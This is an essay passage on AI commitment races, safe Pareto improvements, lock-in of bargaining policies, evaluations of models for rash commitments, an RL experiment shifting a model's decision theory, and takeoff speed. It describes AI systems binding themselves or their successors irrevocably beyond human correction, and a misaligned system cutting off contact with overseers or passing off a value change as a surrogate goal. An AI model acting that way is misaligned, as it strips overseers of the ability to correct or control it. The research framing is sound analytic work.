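DiGiovanni's main reply to such policies would apply even if someone solved these practical problems. He grants that a rival who knows about the policy has no reason to make an unfair commitment. But the rival may have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy. That commitment could have been reasonable given what it believed at the time, and the rival can't back down once it learns what the policy actually is.

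The Chicken payoffs from earlier show how much this matters. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. Bob is thinking about throwing out his steering wheel, and Alice will see it if he does. This is unprofitable for him only if Alice then swerves less than 91% of the time. Suppose she would swerve 90% of the time, but Bob doesn't know this and thinks she may be a pushover who always swerves. The table compares her policy with two alternatives.

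| Alice's response once Bob has committed | Bob's average | Alice's average | How likely Bob must think it that Alice is a pushover before committing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 1 | −1 | Committing always pays |
| Swerves 90% of the time | −0.1 | −1.9 | More than 9% |
| Never swerves | −10 | −10 | More than 91% |

Under the 90% policy, Alice loses fairly little if Bob commits by mistake, but he also has little reason to avoid the mistake. Unless he is at least 91% confident that she uses this policy, he will commit, and they will crash one time in ten. A policy of never swerving would deter him even if he thought she was probably a pushover, but if he committed anyway, they would certainly crash. Alice can choose a policy in between, but the more strongly it deters Bob, the more damaging his mistakes become. These figures are illustrative, and the balance would differ with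 other payoffs, but the example shows that a policy that works well when everyone knows about it can deter poorly when rivals are unsure.

Bob may reason the same way as Alice. In the discussion of Samin's post, a commenter argued that threateners and their targets seem to face the same decision. A target wants a policy of not giving in to threats, so that others won't threaten it, while a threatener wants a policy of not backing down when refused, so that others will give in. Telling agents to ignore the other side's commitments doesn't settle which of them should prevail. The commenter allowed that something may favour the targets, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but thought other considerations could favour the threateners.

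### An attempt to make clashes less destructive

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, tries to solve the problem of both sides making commitments in ignorance (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It considers superintelligent systems so far apart that they can deal with each other only by simulation. The post argues that such systems are not under much time pressure, because each needs to commit only before it examines the other's commitment and before it becomes too complex for the other to examine. Until then, it can avoid looking and think for as long as it likes.

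The systems might still choose demands that overlap, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the size of the overlap. In its example, two parties each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. As these penalties feed back on each other, both parties end up with 47%, a modest loss.

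The further penalty discourages bluffing. Without it, a party could make an excessive demand at no risk. If it demanded 70%, it would get 70% when its rival demanded only 30%, and would still get 49% when its rival demanded 51%. With the penalty, a party that demands 70% against 51% gets 28%, and its rival gets 9%, if both follow the same rule.

Losses grow quickly as the demands overlap more. When both parties make the same demand, each loses three percentage points for every point the demand exceeds 50%. Two systems that each demanded 60%, like the successors in DiGiovanni's example, would keep 20% each, which is better than the 10% each got from the war imagined earlier but much worse than the 40% either could have had by conceding. If both demanded two thirds, they would destroy the whole pie. The rule therefore works only if the systems can already guess each other's demands fairly well.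 The post assumes that they can, on the ground that superintelligent beings are not stupid.

Its author soon added a note, dated 13 April, putting the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced before it had committed. A second note three days later reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to any rival that became rigid before it could have known about the exception. The agent would avoid some damaging clashes without encouraging anyone to become rigid, since the exception applies only to rivals who didn't know about it. But if agents adopt such exceptions, the rivals that committed blindly do best, and the race may return. The author still thought that the graduated penalties might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster, which is a much weaker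 claim than the one in the title.

### Does general intelligence bring skill at bargaining?

DiGiovanni doubts that skill at handling commitment races comes automatically with general intelligence. He considers the problem surprisingly subtle, and unlike anything a capable system would have met unless it had thought about the subject specifically. He therefore thinks it complacent to assume that early AGI systems will definitely reason about it better than human specialists. People might also pass their own mistakes on to AI systems. DiGiovanni gives the example of training a system to follow a fair bargaining policy without any other safeguard, which he thinks is probably a bad decision.

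This shows only that bargaining skill could arrive late. A cautious system may also be able to avoid the worst mistakes without any theory of bargaining, by recognizing that it doesn't yet understand commitment races and waiting. But waiting can leave it worse off if a rival commits first. In the example of the two systems that could study for a year, a system whose rival committed immediately got 40 if it studied and an average of 42 if it committed immediately too.

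SPIs could reduce how much skill systems need. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, observe that even players who can make credible joint commitments may fail to agree on a settlement because they disagree about what would happen without one. Each may expect to do well without a settlement and so see no reason to accept the other's proposal. Token games, like the seaway game described earlier, avoid this dispute because both players can expect to gain without agreeing on who would have won.

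Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games and found that these made such an improvement possible much more often than earlier methods did. If these results carry over to real disputes, two systems with incompatible ideas of fairness could still avoid the worst outcomes. But they would have to know about the option and not already have made a commitment that excludes it.

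### Testing whether current models would rule out better options

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test current AI models for behaviour that could prevent the use of an SPI later, which it calls *SPI-incompatible* behaviour. One kind of SPI is an agreement to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A system could not take part if it had irrevocably bound itself to launch a real attack whenever a rival refused its demands.

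DiGiovanni's research agenda lists several failures to look for. A model might recommend or make a commitment that rules out SPIs, including when a user asks for it, or fail to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable. It might misunderstand the concept even after reading a definition, or reject an SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives. It might be overconfident about questions experts disagree about. Or it might make a high-stakes commitment without first looking into alternatives, despite having the time and tools. DiGiovanni wants to start with ordinary conversations, then move on to negotiations in which AI agents delegate to subordinate agents, and then to more elaborate simulations, such as versions of the board game Diplomacy.

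The tests concentrate on unambiguous errors because a model can have good reasons to decline an SPI. This makes failures easier to interpret but leaves out many cases in which experts would disagree about the wise choice. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes his recommended workflow for such tests, some next steps, and his rough sense of what counts as unambiguously bad. In its summer update, the Center on Long-Term Risk called the guide a brief report on initial work and said very limited capacity was holding the agenda back. Neither the update nor the guide's abstract names the models tested or gives a failure rate.

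DiGiovanni's informal impression in the agenda is that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some tasks. This is relevant evidence from people who know the subject well, but it reflects one small group's experience with a difficult new theory. A model could also reason badly about the theory and still be sensible enough to avoid an irrevocable threat.

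DiGiovanni thinks that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of the high-stakes bargaining prompts used in the tests, and he is uncertain how well results from current models will apply to future ones. He also warns that training models to avoid these failures could have large, harmful side effects on the rest of their behaviour, so he prefers to correct narrow errors rather than change how models bargain in general.

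Committing without looking into alternatives is the failure on his list that bears most directly on the lock-in argument, because a commitment race would reward that kind of haste. Tests in which a user asks for the commitment are harder to interpret, since a model may commit out of obedience even if it would have chosen differently by itself. Obedience could still lead to lock-in if the people giving the instructions were careless.

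DiGiovanni also plans to test whether models do better after reading material about SPIs. If a short explanation were enough to stop a model from endorsing rash commitments, the problem would mainly be missing knowledge, which developers could easily supply. If models still made the same errors after reading it, that would be more reason to doubt that they will learn to bargain well in time.

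## Do early policies matter only if binding comes before correction?

A system that bargains badly does lasting harm only if nobody corrects its policy in time. The system itself, the people in charge of it, or a wiser system that later takes over could make the correction. Whether any of them can do so in time depends on the order of three events.

### Three moments and their possible orders

*Binding* is the moment after which the system can no longer change its own policy. People may still be able to change it, for instance by restoring an older copy of the system. *Loss of human control* is the moment after which people can't change the policy, because they are dead, shut out or dependent on the system. The *arrival of a wiser system* is the moment when a system appears that understands bargaining better and can override the policy, not just advise against it.

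These moments can come in six orders, three of which have much the same result:

| Order of events | Who can correct a bad policy | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, loss of human control, wiser system | People, until they lose control | Yes, if people miss it, at least until a wiser system arrives |
| Loss of human control, binding, wiser system | Only the system itself, before it binds | Yes, unless the system changes its mind first, at least until a wiser system arrives |
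| Binding, wiser system, loss of human control | People at first, then the wiser system as well | Only if both leave it alone |
| Wiser system before binding (three orders) | The wiser system, and people while they have control | Only if the wiser system shares the mistake |

Suppose a system binds itself to a reckless demand in March, people lose control of it in June, and a wiser system would take over in December. People have three months to notice the mistake. If they miss it, the reckless demand governs every dispute until December. The wiser system may also never take over. And if the binding covers successors, as when a system locks its successor into demanding 60% of a resource, even a far more capable successor would have no power to change the demand.

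If the wiser system arrives in May instead, someone can always correct the policy, even though the system bound itself first. Early binding alone is therefore not enough to make a bad policy last.

### The strict claim

The table suggests that an early bargaining policy matters in the long run only if an irrevocable commitment to it comes before correction. A commitment is irrevocable if neither people nor a later system can undo it.

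The reasoning is that a policy remains provisional as long as someone can still change it. If a system demands 60% for ten years and then binds itself to whatever a wiser successor recommends, its old demand need not affect anything afterwards. On this view, people worried about AI conflict could concentrate on preventing hasty irrevocable commitments and leave other bargaining questions to later systems. But an early policy might do lasting damage in several ways even without such a commitment.

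### Wars that nobody committed to

Two AI systems could fight a ruinous war even if neither had bound itself to anything. Each might overestimate its own strength and refuse a settlement that it would have accepted a week later. Both could change their policies at any time and may regret them afterwards, but neither the change nor the regret would restore what the war destroyed.

Suppose a bad but revisable policy carries a 5% chance of such a war each year. If a wiser system takes over after one year, the chance that the war comes first is 5%, but if it takes over after ten years, the chance is about 40%.

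Clifton and colleagues argue that credible commitment and disclosure cannot by themselves prevent conflicts caused by miscoordination or conflict-prone preferences. A system might acquire such preferences if its developers trained it alongside another system and kept whichever scored higher, because each could gain by lowering the other's score. It might then be willing to fight without having committed to do so.

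DiGiovanni notes that even if nobody rules SPIs out, AI systems might also fail to put them in place before conflict breaks out. He gives this danger less emphasis in his agenda because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to prioritize using it. This reason concerns what developers will accept, so it doesn't settle which danger is greater.

Wars of this kind are counterexamples to the strict claim. They are consistent with a broader version, in which some irreversible event must come before correction, because the war is such an event. The difference matters in practice because even a perfectly enforced ban on irrevocable commitments would not prevent these wars.

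### When overseers cannot correct the system

An intent-aligned system can guard against acting on a bad policy by asking its overseers before doing anything irreversible. Clifton and colleagues survey the conditions under which such systems might still enter conflicts that their overseers don't endorse. For this to happen, the system must lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseers want, and consulting them must also fail to prevent the conflict. The system might misunderstand, for example, how bad its overseers think a particular conflict would be, or how they want it to reason about difficult bargaining problems.

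A conflict is unendorsed, in the paper's sense, if the overseers would have rejected it on reflection at the time they deployed the system. So it can be unendorsed even if the overseers have since died or someone has talked them into approving it.

Consultation could fail for several reasons. The overseers may be dead, out of reach, or too slow if a rival's attack needs an answer within seconds. They may approve the mistake because they understand commitment races no better than the system does, or because they rely on the system's summary of the dispute. The system may also never ask, because it doesn't recognize that a step is irreversible. For example, an instruction to a subordinate agent can look routine until the agent has acted on it.

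Overseers lose control if they die or can't be reached, but they can also approve a mistake while still in control. A long correction window therefore helps only if somebody is likely to recognize the problem before the window closes.

The loss of overseers can make a policy permanent. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI needs human approval to change its values, but a war has killed everyone who could give it. The AI can therefore no longer adopt a *surrogate goal*, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what it really values. Nobody meant the approval requirement as a bargaining commitment, the AI didn't choose it, and people could have lifted it at any time before the war.

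This case also contradicts the strict claim if "commitment" means a deliberate act by the AI. It fits the broader version, because the deaths are irreversible and come before correction. Anyone who looked only for moments when AI systems commit themselves would miss the danger, because the ban would have seemed cautious and reversible when the developers wrote it.

DiGiovanni calls this kind of problem *implementation lock-out*, meaning that early agents leave their successors unable to carry out an SPI. The exception he wants developers to include would let an AI change its values if the new value is a surrogate goal and the AI cannot check with humans. Whether this is as safe as he thinks depends on how tightly developers define the exception. A misaligned system seeking new values would have a reason to cut off contact with its overseers or to describe the change as a surrogate goal.

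DiGiovanni plans to collect a range of such scenarios and, ideally, draw from them a checklist of simple risk factors for developers and AI systems. He would reconsider the checklist if most of the risk turned out to come from broad race dynamics, which are hard to influence reliably, or if people and AI systems could avoid most mistakes just by knowing more about SPIs. In the second case, putting good material about SPIs into training data might be enough.

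### Attitudes that evidence does not correct

A *decision theory* is an account of what makes a choice rational. The main theories agree about most everyday choices but disagree about some cases in which one agent's choice is evidence about another's. Suppose two copies of a language model each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

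Under *causal decision theory*, each copy should defect, because its choice cannot cause the other copy to do anything and defecting earns one more point whatever the other does. Under *evidential decision theory*, each copy should cooperate, because its cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Playing the game many times won't settle this disagreement, because a causal decision theorist can agree that pairs of cooperating copies score higher and still say that each copy passed up a point it could have had.

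DiGiovanni, citing Cooper and colleagues, says attitudes like these are not self-correcting. He asks whether the attitudes of early AI systems and people might influence later systems' incentives to use SPIs, even if nobody locks those attitudes in. He considers such questions important but less tractable or urgent than the lock-out problems in the main part of his agenda.

Greater intelligence may not help. Manifund's *acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, a funding proposal, argues that an agent that can influence its successors' decision theory will want them to reason roughly as it does. It adds that early AI systems might also persuade people, because most people know little about decision theory and can talk to a language model much more easily than to a human expert. These are arguments rather than measurements, but if they hold, a view could spread without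 anyone discovering that it was right.

A superintelligent system's original decision theory would guide how it rewrote itself. This weakens the reply that such a system would notice if its theory was putting it at a disadvantage and would rewrite itself. If a causal decision theorist expects rivals to inspect its code from tomorrow, it has a reason to become a system that cooperates with them, since the change will influence what they do. It has no such reason to cooperate with a rival that predicted its behavior yesterday. An evidential decision theorist may see a reason to cooperate in both cases. Two equally intelligent systems could therefore improve themselves and still end up with different policies.

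Training can also shift these attitudes by accident. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment that trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the game above, played against copies of itself. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If half the answers cooperate, for example, each cooperator averages about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. The training therefore rewards defection, even though each answer would average 1 if all 16 cooperated.

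After 70 rounds of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about causal and evidential decision theory, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal, and only two changed the other way.

The shift depended on the question's wording. When the researchers asked whether cooperating with a copy is irrational, the model answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in this game, the model answered yes 0 times out of 20 both before and after training. This looks more like a changed leaning than a settled conviction. The researchers caution that they simplified the setup to make the effect easy to observe. They think that developers are very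 unlikely to train models directly on such games and that later training might easily override the effect.

Inherited attitudes are the best counterexample to the strict claim, and they also challenge the broader one. They could influence bargaining across many generations of AI systems without any commitment or other single irreversible event. The table assumes that a wiser system will eventually be able to recognize a bad policy, but a more capable system may not be wiser in this respect.

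The ideas at issue can be called *wisdom concepts*. They affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but nobody can clearly verify which view of them is correct. Examples include decision theory and the question of what makes a belief rational. A system could excel at everything its developers can test and still reason about these questions from a starting point that the developers would reject on careful reflection.

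A system can settle such questions too early even when it is trying to keep them open. Suppose it binds itself to do whatever the wisest version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wisest" using the theory of probability it currently accepts. If it later rejects that theory, the commitment will still tie it to the old one.

The counterexample is limited, however, because a short course of training moved Kimi's answers in one direction, and further training could presumably move them back. People who control a system can therefore correct attitudes that evidence alone would not, if they know the attitudes matter and can agree on better ones. Once people lose that control, the attitudes may last indefinitely. Even then, they do damage only if they lead to harmful decisions, and nobody has shown how much they would affect actual disputes between AI systems.

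### Expectations that outlast a policy

An abandoned policy can still hurt the player who held it, because it can affect what rivals do. In the earlier game of Chicken, suppose Alice used to swerve whenever Bob had committed, but now swerves only 90% of the time. If Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that she hasn't changed, he still expects to gain by committing, so he commits and they crash one time in ten.

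Until Bob commits, Alice can try to correct his expectation. Once he throws out the wheel, he has made an irrevocable commitment, though Alice has not. The strict claim covers this case if it includes commitments by anyone who relied on the early policy.

Expectations can also persist before anyone commits. A system gives up almost nothing by announcing a new policy, so rivals may not believe the announcement. Systems may also judge one another by crude signs, because they fear that a rival could exploit responses based on finer details. But better evidence could still change these expectations unless the systems act irreversibly first.

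DiGiovanni describes a related problem for SPIs, which he calls *incentive lock-out*. All the parties could carry out an SPI, but some no longer have a reason to agree to it. Because an SPI makes conflict less harmful, a system may be tempted to demand more, much as insurance can make people less careful. Rivals will therefore take part only if they don't expect this to lead to higher demands.

DiGiovanni gives two ways rivals might judge this. A system satisfies *participation independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made had its rival not joined the SPI. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the rival would not join. For example, a system satisfies only participation independence if it demands 60% whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded 50% had it known that the rival would stay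 out.

Researchers have not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, choices made long before any negotiation could matter. For example, developers might train a system to bargain more aggressively because they expect an SPI to protect it, and rivals might then refuse to take part. The order of protective measures could also matter, since surrogate goals may work only if a system adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

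A later system could lower its demands but might be unable to prove what it would have demanded under different circumstances. The obstacle to agreement is then a history that nobody can change, rather than a commitment. That history matters only while rivals have no other reason to trust the system. The obstacle is less permanent than an irrevocable threat, because a new method of proof could remove it.

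### Whether people would notice in time

If people still control an AI system when something goes wrong, the outcome depends partly on how quickly they act. They must first notice the problem, and a bad bargaining policy may have no visible effect until a dispute arises. If a system locked its successor into an unwise demand, people might see no sign of it until it was too late to change the demand. Even good monitoring would not help if the system could make the demand irrevocable within seconds.

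## How does the speed of AI progress change the argument?

A faster takeoff could raise or lower the risk of lock-in. It gives people less time to notice a bad bargaining policy and repair it, but it may also leave one powerful actor with nobody to bargain with, and it may bring wiser systems sooner. A gradual takeoff gives people time to learn from small failures, but rival systems with poor judgement go on bargaining for years.

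### How to measure takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by calendar time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A three-month takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale, but fast on the simpler division, where fast means days to months and slow means years or longer.

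Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test for takeoff speed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If output grows by 15%, 18%, 20% and 25% in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff is slow, because output had already doubled over the first four years. If growth in those four years is instead 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, output has risen by only 43% when the doubling year begins, and the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff would be dramatic, since doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy has recently grown by about 3%.

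Neither measure fits the bargaining problem well. World output can lag far behind events inside an AI company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help AI systems improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In its model, algorithmic progress can accelerate while output growth does not. A company's internal systems might therefore learn to bind their successors while the economy still looked normal and Christiano's test detected nothing.

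Calendar time has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show how much people or AI systems can do in a given period. Six weeks is too short for most legislatures to pass a law, but two programs that need an hour to check each other's commitments could do so about a thousand times. Lock-in depends on how long the dangerous period lasts compared with the time people need to repair a policy and the time rivals need to verify a commitment.

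Most of the evidence from 2026 uses a third measure, which compares the current rate of improvement in AI systems with an earlier rate. This is easier to observe than a takeoff that has not happened, but it doesn't directly measure how long the takeoff would last.

### Less time for repair, but fewer years of rivalry

Suppose people need six months to repair an AI system after the first sign of a bargaining failure, because they must investigate, agree on the cause, retrain the system and replace the old one. If five years pass between the first AI systems that bargain badly over small stakes and the first that can commit irrevocably over large ones, people can complete this cycle ten times. If six months pass, they can complete it once, and if six weeks pass, they can't complete it.

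Institutions are unlikely to speed up as much as AI progress does. Cunningham and colleagues think that regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures might fall behind accelerating capabilities, and that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place. In work listed in *Our research* by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Overseers deciding that quickly might approve a bargaining policy they would have rejected given a month to study it.

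On the other hand, a fast takeoff brings successors sooner, which leaves fewer disputes for an unwise system to mishandle. This helps only if the successors are wiser about bargaining. Cunningham and colleagues consider acceleration more likely in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across all capabilities. Binding a successor is largely a programming task, but it is hard to check whether a system has the right view of decision theory or fairness. A fast but narrow takeoff could therefore let systems bind themselves well before they had the judgement to do so wisely, which is the order the lock-in argument requires.

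Later AI systems may also inherit behaviour from earlier ones. In another piece that Forethought lists, James Tillman identifies four sources of inertia in how developers want AI systems to behave: training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations. Behaviour that developers chose as a provisional default could persist in much more capable systems. This inertia isn't irrevocable, but a company that releases a new system every few weeks has less opportunity to reconsider which behaviour it carries over.

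Speed also affects how many parties are left to bargain. Clifton notes that one might expect rapid jumps in capability to make a single dominant actor more likely than gradual progress would. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its research suddenly becomes ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old rate. This may give the leader a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. The gap will be smaller if the rival steals the leader's systems or reproduces its methods sooner.

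Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take this possibility seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to GovAI's summary, the paper warns that rapid acceleration could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A fast takeoff might therefore end the bargaining problem by producing one winner, but only after a tense period with several contenders.

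If progress is gradual, rivals are more likely to stay close to one another and keep bargaining. Each extra year gives people time to improve their early systems, but those systems also face more disputes in that time.

Whether speed helps or hurts overall depends on what creates the opportunities for a permanent mistake. In an invented example, AI passes through ten generations before a system arrives that can be trusted to bargain well. Each generation lasts six months in a gradual takeoff and two weeks in a fast one, so the whole process takes either five years or 20 weeks. Every new generation may bring a 5% chance of a permanent mistake, for example because developers must fix a new set of instructions each time. Or the 5% chance may come with every six months of rivalry, however many generations that includes. If people learn from experience in the gradual takeoff, they halve the risk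 after each generation. In the fast takeoff they have no time to learn.

| What creates the 5% chance of a permanent mistake | Gradual, people learn | Gradual, people don't learn | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new generation of AI | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Each six months of rivalry | 10% | 40% | 4% |

If the risk comes with each generation, a fast takeoff is four times as dangerous as a gradual one in which people learn, and no worse than a gradual one in which they don't. If the risk comes with the passage of time, the fast takeoff is the safest of the three. Both kinds of risk are probably present. Mistakes in training or in instructions to successors mostly come with each generation, while crises between governments that rely on AI systems mostly come with the passage of time. The example also assumes that people notice their failures, but they may not notice them until a major dispute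 arises.

### How often would two commitments collide?

Fast progress could also bring commitments closer together. In the earlier example, two systems each picked a random moment within 100 days to lock in a high demand, unless one learned of the other's commitment in time, and only the verification delay varied. The same model, which is an illustration and not a published estimate, can also show the effect of a shorter window. The window has length *W*, the verification delay is *v*, and the two systems pick their moments independently, with every moment in the window equally likely.

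Both agents commit blindly if their chosen moments are less than *v* apart. To find how often this happens, draw a square with sides of length *W*, and plot the first agent's moment along one side and the second agent's along the other. The points at which the two moments are at least *v* apart form two triangles in opposite corners, which together have an area of (*W* − *v*)². Dividing by the area of the square gives the chance that one agent sees the other's commitment in time. The chance that neither does is therefore

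1 − (1 − *v*/*W*)².

The table applies this formula to shorter and shorter windows, as might occur if AI progress speeds up.

| Length of the window | Chance of collision if the delay stays at one week | Chance if the delay shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 4% | 4% |
| 25 weeks | 8% | 4% |
| 5 weeks | 36% | 4% |
| 2 weeks | 75% | 4% |

The last column is constant because the chance depends only on the ratio of *v* to *W*. To keep the chance at 4% in a two-week window, the agents would have to confirm each other's commitments in just under seven hours. If AI made verification five times faster while the window became 25 times shorter, the delay would be 1.4 days and the chance would rise to 19%.

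Parts of verification would probably speed up along with everything else. If the commitment is a piece of software, a faster AI system can read it, test it and search for proofs about it more quickly. Checking a proof is also the kind of task at which Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve soonest. Two AI systems in the same data centre, under an operator they both trust, might come close to the proportional case.

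Verification would be harder between rival states or companies. One side may need to confirm which program actually controls the other's weapons or computers, which could require inspectors, access to buildings and permission from people who have reasons to refuse it. These steps don't become 25 times faster just because AI research does. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about AI research, where a scarce, irreplaceable input limits the benefit of having more of the others. The systems under inspection would also be growing more complex. According to GovAI, Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in advance for agreements to slow AI progress. That advice makes most sense if the tools wouldn't otherwise be ready in time.

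For commitments over large stakes, verification therefore probably speeds up, but by less than the rest of AI progress. The true figure would lie between the two columns, and it would be further from the proportional case if more of the checking requires people or physical access.

The assumption of random timing may be less realistic than either assumption about the delay. If a commitment race led both agents to act within the first two weeks, a one-week delay would give a 75% chance of collision, even if the takeoff lasted a decade. But agents that wait until they can verify each other promptly can avoid collisions even in a short window.

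The calculation also assumes two agents. If a gradual takeoff always leaves two comparable rivals, a 50-week window and a one-week delay lead to a collision in 4% of cases. A fast takeoff with a two-week window and the same delay would match that rate if it left two comparable rivals only about one time in 19. If it left them half the time, about 38% of cases would end in a collision. Fast progress therefore reduces the overall risk of collision only if it makes a single dominant actor very likely.

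### The feedback loop behind a fast takeoff

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, March 2025) examines a version of this loop that needs no new computer chips. AI systems would find better training methods, network designs and data, then run the improved software on existing hardware. Progress could be especially rapid because nobody would have to wait for factories.

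Eth and Davidson argued that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each discovery to take more work than the last. They also found possible workarounds for two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the large amount of computing power often needed to test new algorithms.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explored the automation of AI research at an expert workshop in July 2025. According to its report, some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

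Two later papers that Forethought lists describe further limits on speed. Davidson is sceptical that a shortage of training data would stop an intelligence explosion, but expects it to slow one down. Toby Ord considers the *generation time*, the time each round of the loop takes. He shows that progress can rise towards infinity at a definite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without rising towards infinity at a definite date. If each round required a new three-month training run, there could be at most four rounds in a year, however clever the researchers became. People would then have a few months to inspect each generation, although a large jump between generations could still surprise them.

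Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to estimate the loop's strength and asked whether it could produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. If researchers and AI systems then find further improvements more than 1% faster, progress accelerates by itself. If they find them exactly 1% faster, progress continues at a constant exponential rate, and if the speedup is smaller, progress slows unless somebody adds more people or computers.

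In their calibration, this condition depends on three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort;
- how much useful research effort a more capable AI system adds;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

Progress is self-sustaining if the product of the three quantities exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first to 1, since estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third to 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. On this scale, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For progress to be self-sustaining, the second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

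As a rough comparison, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become roughly nine times as productive.

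This suggests that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. The other numbers are also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calibration assumes, each unit of effort is improving algorithms less than assumed, unless algorithmic progress has also accelerated. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

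### Has AI research already sped up?

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two conditions, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress in AI capabilities must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI's research work, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, caused the increase.

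In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) The company's estimates soon rose. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a figure of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace from the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

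METR published its own assessment that same week, after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that percentage from the public version, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

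Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. If the central estimates are right, overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7 or 1.8. That meets the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of an overall doubling, but not if AI must double the pace by itself. The lower end of METR's range would not meet the threshold under either reading.

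Even a true doubling would not prove that progress has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which a "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback loop with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below. Better research tools could double the pace of progress while leaving the number below 1. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, so people who wait for an obvious speed-up before repairing their systems' bargaining policies might start late.

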